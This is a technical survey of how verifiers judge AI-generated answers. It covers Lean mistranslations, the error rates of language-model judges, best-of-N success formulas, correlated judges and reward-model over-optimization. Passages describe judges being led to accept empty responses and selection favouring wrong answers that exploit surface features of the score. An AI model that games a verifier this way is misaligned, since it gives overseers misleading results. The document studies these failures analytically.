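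Somebody still has to translate the original problem from ordinary language into Lean. The kernel checks only the Lean version, so it cannot detect a translation that changes the problem's meaning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes many ways this can happen. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The claim that (a − b) + b = a is true of integers, but it is false if the translator declares a and b as natural numbers. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side is 3. No one can prove the translated statement, so the checker will reject every attempt, even though the original problem has a solution.

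Other mistakes make a problem easier. A translator may include an inequality but leave out the instruction to determine when the two sides are equal. Or the assumptions may contradict each other, in which case any conclusion can be proved. An AI system called Aristotle proved a version of Paul Erdős's problem 124 that was weaker than the mathematician had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistranslation until the proof turned out to be trivial.

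Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and got 4,833 warnings. For 398 of them, the software established mechanically that the statement was defective. The other warnings may be harmless, and the versions overlap, so these numbers don't give an error rate. In a smaller test, the team corrected 20 unprovable statements. One theorem-proving model then solved three of them and another solved two, though neither had solved any of the originals. Success rates fell when the team tested models on a corrected version of another benchmark, whose original statements were too weak.

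Language models can help find mistranslations, but they are not yet reliable enough to replace people. On 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. A theorem's statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so a person who checks only the statement still saves most of the work. Without that check, wrong answers can be accepted. Gupta and Joshi cite a system that has a model translate answers into Lean before trying to prove them, and only 84.5% of the answers it accepts are correct.

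The software around the kernel can also fail. A bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 let some incomplete proofs appear to succeed. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that it affected at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

### Verifiers that are language models

When no answer key, test or formal statement is available, the verifier usually has to be a model. A scoring model, like the verifiers of Cobbe and colleagues, reads the problem and the attempt and outputs a number. The developer sets a threshold, and attempts that score above it are accepted. Raising the threshold lowers both the TPR and the FPR, so the developer can partly choose whether the verifier errs towards accepting wrong attempts or rejecting correct ones.

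For instance, Gupta and Joshi report that the scoring model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions in one study but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its J is 0.59, far below the example verifier's 0.85. But an acceptance from it multiplies the odds that an attempt is correct by about 30, compared with 18 for the example verifier. On the harder problem from the background section, where 1% of attempts are correct, its precision would be about 23%, compared with the example verifier's 15%. Someone who mainly needs accepted answers to be right might therefore prefer it, despite its lower J. However, the wrong solutions in that study were deliberately corrupted versions of real ones, and a policy's natural mistakes may be harder to spot.

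A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. These verifiers tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Model judges can also be led to accept empty responses.

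Language-model verifiers reject correct work mainly on hard problems. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Their case studies suggest that these rejections happen partly because the verifier often solves the problem itself and compares results. If it gets the problem wrong, it rejects a correct solution for not matching its own. Gupta and Joshi report that a verifier in this study rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6% in the easiest.

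Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, models that solved problems better also checked solutions better. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 0.65, however good the verifier was at solving. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of wrong attempts rejected, which equals (1 + J)/2, so J levelled off at about 0.30. The study's largest open model had 72 billion parameters and its only closed model was GPT-4o, so a current reasoning model may well do better.

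A process verifier usually rejects an attempt if any step looks wrong, so it is prone to false alarms like OPV's on undergraduate problems. Its training labels are also hard to get right. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, the step-by-step dataset that Lightman and colleagues collected.

A process verifier may also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason. Its verdict counts as correct, but it may miss the same flaw next time. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore provides correct and flawed solutions in subjects including medicine, mathematics and programming, with expert notes on most of the errors. It scores a model separately on its verdict and on whether it found the error the expert identified.

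### Measuring the error rates

These tendencies help a developer choose which verifiers to try. To find out how often a particular verifier errs on a particular policy's work, the developer can:

1. Decide what counts as correct and choose a trusted check for it.
2. Collect a sample of the policy's own attempts at problems like those it will face, and group the problems by difficulty.
3. Label every attempt with the trusted check, without showing the labellers the verifier's verdicts.
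4. Run the verifier on the same attempts with exactly the settings it will have in use, and count acceptances, rejections and crashes separately.
5. In each group, calculate the TPR from the correct attempts and the FPR from the wrong ones.
6. Put an interval around each rate.

A verifier's measured precision can depend heavily on what counts as a correct answer. *Theoria* (2026) describes a system that either certifies an answer to a difficult exam question or declines to. The system certified 105 answers. When graders required a strict match with the answer key, 96 were correct, a precision of 91.4%. When they also gave credit for defensible answers that differed from the key in convention or interpretation, all 105 were correct. The 95% intervals, 84.5% to 95.4% and 96.5% to 100%, don't overlap.

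A second model is a poor substitute for a trusted check. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports on 105 solutions that a step-by-step verifier had certified. A GPT-family model rejected the reasoning in 25 that had reached the right answer. But the two models disagreed about 11 of the 57 solutions that Claude also audited, and no person checked which model was right, so we don't know how many of the 25 were flawed. Unit tests can serve as a trusted check for programs if someone has first measured the tests' error rates. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, used only problems whose tests had accepted more than 90% of correct submissions and rejected more than 90% of wrong ones. That threshold is strict enough for comparing verifiers, but too loose to show that a verifier almost never errs.

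*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) followed several of these steps in a small audit. Two annotators labelled 200 cases without seeing the verifier's verdicts, agreed on 96% and resolved the rest. The verifier misjudged two of the 100 valid cases and two of the 100 invalid ones, an error rate of 2.0% for each. The labels that came with the cases were also wrong 2% of the time, so they were worth checking. But the cases were constructed for the audit, which makes the result less informative about the mistakes a policy would make by itself.

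An error rate of 2 in 100 is also less precise than it looks. The Wilson interval is a common way to show the uncertainty. If x of n attempts are accepted and q = x/n, the interval runs between

[q + z²/(2n) ± z √(q(1 − q)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 2 in 100, it runs from about 0.6% to 7.0%.

For the example verifier, 40 acceptances among 800 wrong attempts give an FPR between 3.7% and 6.7%, and 180 acceptances among 200 correct attempts give a TPR between 85% and 93%. On the harder problem there were only 10 correct attempts, and the verifier accepted nine. This gives a TPR interval of 60% to 98%, which is nearly useless. The developer would need about 20,000 attempts at that problem to get 200 correct ones.

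The developer can label equal numbers of correct and wrong attempts, as in the 200-case audit, but must then use the policy's real success rate to calculate precision. The result is very sensitive to small uncertainties in the FPR. On the harder problem, with a TPR of 0.90, an increase in the FPR from 3.7% to 6.7% lowers precision from 20% to 12%.

### How many attempts to label

To get a precision of about 90% on that problem with the same TPR, the verifier would need an FPR of only 0.1%. Suppose a developer tests it on n wrong attempts and it rejects them all. If the true FPR is f and the attempts are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − f)^n. The largest f that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

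(1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

With no acceptances among 300 wrong attempts, the developer can say only that the FPR is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Any acceptance raises the requirement:

| Wrong attempts accepted | Upper bound on FPR | Wrong attempts needed to show FPR below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |

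A verifier that meets the target may still fail the test. If its true FPR is 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the chance that it accepts none of 3,000 wrong attempts is only 22%. The developer should plan for a larger sample unless the verifier's true FPR is likely to be far below the permitted rate.

Labelling is slow if the trusted check is an expert. At 20 minutes per attempt, an expert needs 1,000 hours to label 3,000 wrong attempts. If the policy is right 90% of the time, the developer also has to go through about 30,000 attempts to find that many wrong ones.

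Labelling errors can make a small FPR impossible to demonstrate. Suppose 30 of 3,000 attempts labelled wrong are actually correct. A verifier with a TPR of 0.90 will accept about 27 of them, so its FPR will appear to be 0.9% even if it never accepts a wrong attempt. Checking every apparent false positive a second time fixes this and takes little work.

The rule also assumes independent attempts, but several attempts at one problem are usually not independent. In *VeRA* (2026), which generates new versions of existing mathematics problems, experts examined 209 versions and found no errors. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. But versions from the same family share a program that computes the answer, so one faulty program could make all their answers wrong. Counting each of the 149 families once raises the bound to 2.0%.

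The loss can be much greater when a developer samples many attempts per problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which verifier failures had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight attempts at the same problem, though problem difficulty may explain part of the correlation. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ the correlation. With this correction, 3,000 attempts in groups of eight are equivalent to about 640 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to nearly 0.5%. Sampling many problems with a few attempts at each is better.

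### Errors that change with the policy

Even a careful measurement gives a verifier's error rates on only one policy's attempts, and the rates can differ for another policy. Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B to verify mathematics solutions from models of different strength. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so its FPR was 0.32 on the weaker model's solutions and 0.83 on the stronger model's.

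The stronger model's mistakes were not simply on harder problems, because Zhou and colleagues kept only problems that every model had got wrong at least once and compared one wrong solution per problem from each model. They suggest that weak models tend to contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, while strong models may make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Errors in the answer keys could also account for some of the difference, since an answer marked wrong is more likely to be correct if it came from a strong model.

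Correct solutions from stronger models were slightly easier to recognize, but this could not offset the loss. Even if the verifier accepted every correct solution from Qwen3-32B, its J would be only 0.17, and an acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by 1.2. If half the solutions were correct, about 55% of the accepted ones would be correct.

The study compared different models rather than one model at successive stages of training, and its verifier had no answer key. Gupta and Joshi consider it only a hypothesis that verifiers with an answer key deteriorate in the same way. Such deterioration seems less likely in an answer matcher, which ignores how plausible the reasoning is. A developer using a verifier that reads reasoning should at least repeat the measurement whenever the policy improves substantially.

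It also makes sense to test a verifier in advance on solutions it is likely to misjudge. Venkatkrishna and colleagues train code verifiers on solutions from weaker models and test them on solutions from stronger ones. They also use nearly correct programs, which pass 70% to 90% of the tests, and programs altered to mislead the verifier. A developer who tests only on obvious mistakes will probably overestimate how well the verifier can judge solutions from a better policy.

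### Errors that verifiers share

An obvious response to an unreliable verifier is to ask several and take a vote. This works well if they make different mistakes. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and calculated how strongly the models' errors were correlated. For k judges with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

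effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correction for correlated judges is the same as for repeated attempts. The average correlation, φ, was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

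People often disagree about such sentence pairs, so some of the shared errors may reflect a consistent difference between how models and people read the question. Problems with objective answers could give a different result. But Kohli found similar numbers on two other sets of sentences and on a task that asked which of two responses was better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. Two judges it examined differed only in the random seed used in training, and their errors were more correlated than those of an average pair.

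Suppose two verifiers each have an FPR of 0.05, and a developer accepts an attempt only if both verifiers accept it. If their errors were independent, 0.25% of wrong attempts would get through. If their errors had a correlation of 0.391, about 2.1% would get through, more than eight times as many.

Shared errors also distort the measurement if the developer uses one of these verifiers to label attempts for the other. Whenever both accept a wrong attempt, the developer records it as correct. If the labeller rejects no correct attempts, the other verifier's FPR would appear to be about 3% when it is really 5%, because the audit would miss two fifths of the wrong attempts that verifier accepts.

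## Picking one answer from many attempts

A developer who has measured a verifier's two error rates can easily calculate the chance that best-of-N selection returns a correct answer. More attempts raise this chance quickly at first, but it levels off at the verifier's precision.

### The success formula

As in the coverage formula, the policy makes N independent attempts, each correct with probability p. The developer submits one of the attempts the verifier accepts, chosen at random. If the verifier rejects all N, the developer submits nothing, which counts as a failure.

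The chance that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it is

a = TPR × p

The chance that the verifier accepts an attempt, right or wrong, is

s = a + FPR × (1 − p)

The verifier rejects all N attempts with probability (1 − s)^N, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. An accepted attempt is correct with probability a/s, however many others the verifier accepts. Multiplying these two probabilities gives

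success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Suppose a policy makes N independent attempts and returns one that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts an attempt with probability s, and an attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a, the probability of returning a correct answer is (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N). As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 but a/s, the verifier's precision, doesn't change, so the success rate can never exceed the precision. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves a more general version of this result that covers several policies at once, and uses it to build a planner that divides a compute budget between attempts and checks.

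For the example verifier, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the formula gives these results on the two problems from the background section:

| Attempts | Success, p = 0.2 | Coverage, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.01 | Coverage, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% | 0.9% | 1% |
| 4 | 52% | 59% | 3% | 4% |
| 16 | 80% | 97% | 10% | 15% |
| 64 | 82% | nearly 100% | 15% | 47% |
| 256 | 82% | 100% | 15% | 92% |

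On the easier problem, 16 attempts bring the success rate close to its ceiling of 82%. On the harder one, the policy almost certainly finds a correct answer within 256 attempts, but the developer still submits a wrong one about 85% of the time.

With a single attempt, this verifier does slightly more harm than good, because it can only reject the one answer available. Iyengar found a larger loss on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Filtering a single attempt through a language-model verifier lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

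To raise the ceiling on the harder problem, the developer should reduce false positives. Raising the TPR from 0.90 to 1 would lift the ceiling only from 15% to 17%, while cutting the FPR tenfold, to 0.5%, would lift it to 65%. The ceiling depends on the verifier only through the ratio TPR / FPR, which the first change increases by a ninth and the second increases tenfold.

A stricter verifier needs more attempts to reach its ceiling. The success formula also holds if the developer stops at the first accepted attempt and submits it. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this takes 1/s attempts on average. On the harder problem, that is about 17 attempts with the example verifier and about 72 with an FPR of 0.5%.

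Mukherjee and colleagues also relate the ceiling to J, the TPR minus the FPR. Rearranged, their result for this procedure is

ceiling − p = p × (1 − p) × J / s

This is why verifiers with the same J can have very different precision. The one that accepts fewer attempts has a smaller s and so a higher ceiling.

When the FPR is zero, false negatives don't affect the ceiling unless the verifier rejects every correct attempt at a particular problem, as a proof checker does when someone has mistranslated the theorem. A verifier that rejects half of all correct attempts and every wrong one will eventually accept a correct answer to the harder problem, after 200 attempts on average.

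### Differences between problems

A developer with many problems to solve should calculate success for each kind of problem and then average the results. Suppose half the problems have p = 0.2 and half have p = 0.01. The average ceiling is about 49%, but putting the average solve rate of 0.105 into the formula would give 68%. Average solve rates can also overstate coverage. According to Iyengar, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have given 96% coverage. Actual coverage was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

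The verifier's error rates vary between problems too, which can raise the ceiling. Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong attempt at 5% of problems and no wrong attempts at the rest. Its overall FPR is still about 0.05, but at p = 0.01 its average ceiling is about 95% rather than 15%, because it almost always picks a wrong answer on those 5% of problems but never does on the rest. Real verifiers fall between this case and one where the FPR is the same on every problem, so a ceiling calculated from one pooled FPR may be too pessimistic. To check whether it is, the developer needs several labelled attempts at each of many problems.

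The ceiling applies to selection from a fixed policy. Training changes p itself, so random errors need not cap it in the same way.

### Coverage without selection

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) showed that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, can far exceed the share for which a selection method picks a correct answer. The study gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in mathematics, formal proof and competitive programming, and up to 250 at each software issue. Coverage kept growing as the number of attempts increased by several orders of magnitude. On competitive programming, the coverage of the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000.

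When Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted 128 MATH problems, the share with at least one correct attempt rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts per problem to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick out the correct answers without an answer key, using the most common answer, the answer with the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to score responses), or the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. With the extra 9,900 attempts, the method that improved most went from choosing the correct answer on 40.50% of problems to 41.41%.

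Voting stalled because it picks the most common answer, which is unlikely to be correct if the policy solves a problem only once in 100 attempts. On such problems, more attempts only make a wrong answer more certain to win the vote. The reward model could in principle have recognized the rare correct solutions, but it wasn't accurate enough.

Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's correct solutions to the easier GSM8K problems to check whether the rare successes were lucky guesses. More than 90% had sound reasoning, including most of those on problems that the model rarely solved. So a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to recognize, at least on problems of that kind.

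Brown and colleagues got much better results on tasks with automatic tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt and 56% with 250, above the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. But the 56% figure treats every attempt that passes the tests as correct, so wrong solutions that pass would inflate it. They also found problems with the tests. For 11.3% of the software issues, rerunning the tests on the same solution could give different results. On 35 of 122 competitive programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset listed as correct.

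### When tests accept wrong programs

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested how often programs that pass a benchmark's original tests also pass a more extensive set. It used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the trusted check. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. Among the programs that passed the original tests, the share that also passed the extended tests estimates the success rate with unlimited attempts.

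One false positive came from a problem that asks for the positive numbers in a list. The program found them but also rounded each one down to a whole number, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. The original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, and these problems accounted for most of the effect.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a developer should allow when a wrong answer does damage. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong program that passed the original tests lost a fixed number of points, and finding no passing program earned nothing. Computation carried no penalty. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With larger penalties, it was sometimes best not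 to use the model at all. With small penalties, some models did best with many more attempts.

This may seem odd, since every attempt at a given problem has the same chance of being correct. If the developer knew p, there would indeed be no reason to stop after a few attempts. An accepted answer is worth submitting if

precision > c / (1 + c)

where c is the cost of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one. At c = 4, the precision must exceed 80%. The example verifier just manages this at p = 0.2, so the developer should keep trying until it accepts something. At p = 0.01 it falls far short, and the developer shouldn't try even once.

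In practice, the developer doesn't know how hard each problem is, and each rejected attempt is evidence that the problem is hard. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. In their model, the policy solves easy problems, which make up 58% of the total, 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones, and the developer submits the first program that passes.

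| Attempt | Chance that it yields the first accepted program, and the program is correct | Same, but the program is wrong | Highest c at which the attempt is worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 0.7 |

After one rejection, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two, to 97%. On a hard problem, only 37% of accepted programs are correct. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should therefore stop after two rejected attempts, even though the computation is free.

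The best limit on attempts depends heavily on this mixture of easy and hard problems. It also depends on whether the developer must submit whatever the tests accept. If the developer can instead run a better check on answers that pass only after many attempts, a much higher limit might be reasonable.

### Whether weak models can catch up

Stroebl and colleagues' best-known claim is that no amount of resampling lets a weak model match the accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. In their data, models with lower accuracy on a single attempt also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. On both benchmarks, some models had ceilings below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt.

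They suggest that weaker models write more fragile programs because they understand the tasks less well. But the success formula predicts much of this pattern without that explanation. If the tests let through the same share of every model's wrong programs, a model that writes more wrong programs will have lower precision.

Iyengar reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released and found that the tests accepted a larger share of wrong programs from stronger models. On HumanEval, they accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this false positive rate rose almost perfectly in step with accuracy, and the ordering was the same on MBPP and a set of competitive programming problems. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues define the false positive rate differently, as the share of accepted programs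 that are wrong (1 minus precision).

Both findings can hold at once. Suppose the weak model solves 10% of problems and the strong one 85%, and the tests accept every correct program. With FPRs of 1.5% and 31%, precision would be 88% for the weak model and 95% for the strong one. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more likely to be correct.

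Whether a weak model can catch up therefore depends on the verifier. To match a strong model that is right with probability A on a single attempt, the weak model needs a verifier for which

TPR / FPR ≥ A / (1 − A) × (1 − p) / p

If the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 20%, the ratio must be at least 36. The example verifier's ratio is only 18, but halving its false positive rate would be enough.

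Better tests have helped, but by less than this so far. The original CodeContests tests have a ratio of 4.6, and the improved tests from Cai and colleagues have a ratio of 9.8. If those ratios held for a policy with p = 0.2, the ceiling would rise from 54% to 71%. At p = 0.01, it would rise only from 4% to 9%.

A weak model can catch up with a stronger one if the verifier is almost perfect. Brown and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, given enough attempts, proved more theorems in Lean than GPT-4o did with one attempt per theorem. The claim that weak models can't catch up is therefore best read as a warning about tests like HumanEval's. GPT-4o was the strongest model that either study ran against those tests, so the results don't show how often wrong programs from current models would pass.

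When verifiers give a score, part of their leniency towards strong models may come from using the same threshold for every policy. Iyengar used 19 reward models as verifiers to compare the wrong answers of two Llama models on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often than the weaker model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each policy so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed the stronger model's wrong answers more often. A developer who remeasures a verifier for a new policy should therefore reset the verifier's threshold too.

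### Choosing the highest score

A scoring verifier lets the developer submit the attempt with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. With many attempts, the winner comes from the very top of the score range, so success depends much more on how reliable the highest scores are than on the average precision of accepted attempts.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out this dependence using the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. The curve runs from the most lenient threshold, where both rates are 1, down towards the origin, where both are 0. Let R be the ratio TPR / FPR that the verifier approaches at the strictest thresholds, which is the slope of the curve where it leaves the origin. As the number of attempts grows, success approaches

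limit = p × R / (p × R + 1 − p)

This is the precision formula again, with the ratio taken at the strictest thresholds. If some correct attempts score higher than any wrong attempt can, the limit is 100%.

Selection between two attempts depends on something quite different. If both are correct, the developer can't go wrong. If only one is, the developer succeeds when it gets the higher score. So

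success with two attempts = p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUC

where AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random correct attempt outscores a random wrong one, counting a tie as half. It averages over the whole range of scores and says little about the top.

The three verifiers with a J of 0.85 from the background section show how misleading a small test can be. Treat acceptance as a score of 1 and rejection as 0, and break ties at random. All three then have an AUC of 0.925. At p = 0.01, their success rates are:

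| Verifier | 2 attempts | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.85, FPR 0 | 1.8% | 13% | 89% | 100% |
| TPR 0.90, FPR 0.05 | 1.8% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
| TPR 0.95, FPR 0.10 | 1.8% | 7% | 9% | 9% |

No test with two attempts per problem could tell these verifiers apart. Dorner and colleagues prove more generally that results up to a given budget, however precisely known, are compatible with eventual success rates of both 0% and 100%. Even if higher scores always mean more reliable attempts, small-budget results usually can't rule out either an eventual success rate of 100% or no further improvement.

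Qwen3 and Llama models served as verifiers in a test of the theory, scoring each solution from 0 to 10. On one GSM8K question, several verifiers performed almost identically with up to three attempts and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, the 4-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 verifiers gave the same accuracy at small sampling budgets but differed increasingly at larger ones. A developer who compared them only at small budgets might well choose the smaller model to save money, then get lower accuracy at larger budgets than the larger model would have given.

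Dorner and colleagues also compared best-of-N with setting a threshold and submitting the first attempt that passes it. Both methods approach the same limit as compute grows. At equal average compute, the threshold method does at least as well under a mild condition on the ROC curve, because it can stop early when a good attempt turns up. However, the number of attempts it needs is unpredictable, and they are hard to run in parallel.

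To reach 90% precision at p = 0.01, a verifier needs a TPR-to-FPR ratio of about 890. It can reach that ratio while rejecting most correct attempts, as long as it rejects wrong ones even more reliably. If its strictest threshold accepts 10% of correct attempts, its FPR must be about 0.011%, and the policy will need about 900 attempts on average to produce one that passes. To show that the FPR is that low, the developer would have to test the verifier on about 27,000 wrong attempts and find that it rejects them all. With the same ratio and a TPR of 0.90, the policy would need only about 100 attempts per answer, and the test only about 3,000 wrong attempts.

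It is hard to predict which way of using a verifier will work better. Iyengar compared choosing the answer scored highest by Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, with choosing an answer that language-model judges had accepted. On MATH-500, Weaver's top-scored answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, and the judges' choice was right about 81% of the time. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Weaver's top-scored answer was right about 43% of the time, while an answer chosen using a single judge's verdict was right 46% to 49% of the time.

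### When more attempts make the answer worse

Picking the attempt with the highest score can make the answer less likely to be correct as N grows, because it also favours attempts whose scores are too high. Researchers call it over-optimization when the score keeps rising while the quality it is supposed to measure falls. If the answer is instead picked at random from the accepted attempts, it does not become less likely to be correct as N grows.

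*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this systematically, using a "gold" reward model as a cheap stand-in for true quality and a less accurate proxy to select responses. It fitted formulas that predicted the gold score from how far selection or reinforcement learning had shifted responses away from those of the original policy. Larger policies gained less from optimization, but the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same, so a more capable policy did not protect against a flawed score.

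Picking the highest-scoring attempt can keep improving results as attempts are added, even when the scores contain errors. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the winner's expected quality keeps rising, half as fast as its score. Expected quality starts to fall only if attempts with the very highest scores are worse on average than attempts with slightly lower ones. For answers that are either right or wrong, Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N can get worse only if the verifier's ROC curve is non-concave, which means that attempts right at some stricter threshold are less likely to be correct than attempts right at a looser one.

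Suppose the example verifier gives scores. Of 1,000 attempts at the easier problem, it still accepts 180 correct ones and 40 wrong ones. Eight of those 40 get the top score because they have some feature, perhaps an unusually confident layout, that no correct attempt has. The other 212 accepted attempts get the same slightly lower score, and the rejected ones get a low score.

| Attempts | Submit a random accepted attempt | Submit the highest score |
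|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 20% |
| 4 | 52% | 52% |
| 16 | 80% | 73% |
| 64 | 82% | 51% |
| 256 | 82% | 11% |

The verifier's true and false positive rates at its acceptance threshold are the same in both columns. Choosing the highest-scoring attempt works best with 14 attempts, when it succeeds 73% of the time. With more attempts, the batch is increasingly likely to include at least one of the flawed attempts, which then gets the highest score and is chosen. Fewer than 1 in 100 attempts are of this kind, so a developer who labelled a few dozen could easily miss them.

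Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) observed the same pattern in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* when they used a real reward model, the open model OASST, to select from several policies' answers to GSM8K problems. As N grew, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward model's score for the chosen answers kept rising. Dorner and colleagues' result implies that the reward model ranked wrong answers above more reliable ones on at least some problems.

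Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can degrade once N passes a critical value. They measure the reward model's error as the squared difference between its score and the true quality, averaged over the policy's ordinary attempts. A reward model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong about rare attempts, which best-of-N finds when N is large.

They also prove a limit that applies to any method of selection. Let ε² be the average squared error and C measure how much more often the ideal policy would give its answers than the actual policy does. In the worst case, the expected quality of the selected answer falls short of the ideal by at least

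¼ × √(C × ε²)

If the ideal policy gives only the actual policy's correct answers, C is 1/p, which is 100 at p = 0.01. The example verifier then misjudges about 5% of attempts, so its average squared error is about 0.05 and the bound is about 0.56. So when correct answers are rare, even a small average error can rule out reliable selection by any algorithm.

Their alternative to best-of-N, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how strongly a high score can favour a rare response. In their GSM8K experiment, its performance did not decline as N grew. A simpler safeguard is to accept every attempt above a threshold and choose among them at random, as in the middle column of the table. This gives up any benefit from unusually reliable top scores, but the developer needs far fewer labels to estimate precision above the threshold than to check the very highest scores.

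More training data for the reward model helps only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model. A curve in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, fitted the results well across model sizes, levels of labelling noise and optimization methods. Between the smallest and largest datasets, M grows 500-fold but √(log M) grows by only about 40%.

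## Dividing a compute budget between attempts and checks

Building a larger training set is a slow way to improve selection. The same money could instead pay for more attempts, more checks of each attempt, longer checks or a better verifier. The best choice depends largely on whether selection is failing because no attempt is correct or because the verifier can't identify a correct one.

Suppose an attempt costs 1 unit and a check half a unit, roughly the ratio for the 10,000-token critiques in the earlier price comparison. The developer can check each attempt once with the example verifier (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.05), or check it three times and accept it if at least two verdicts are favourable. Three checks leave less money for attempts. The success formula gives:

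| Budget | How the developer spends it | Success, p = 0.2 | Success, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 attempts, one check each | 80% | 10% |
| 24 | 9 attempts, three checks with independent errors | 84% | 8% |
| 24 | 9 attempts, three checks that always agree | 73% | 6% |
| 240 | 160 attempts, one check each | 82% | 15% |
| 240 | 96 attempts, three checks with independent errors | 97% | 46% |
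| 240 | 96 attempts, three checks that always agree | 82% | 15% |

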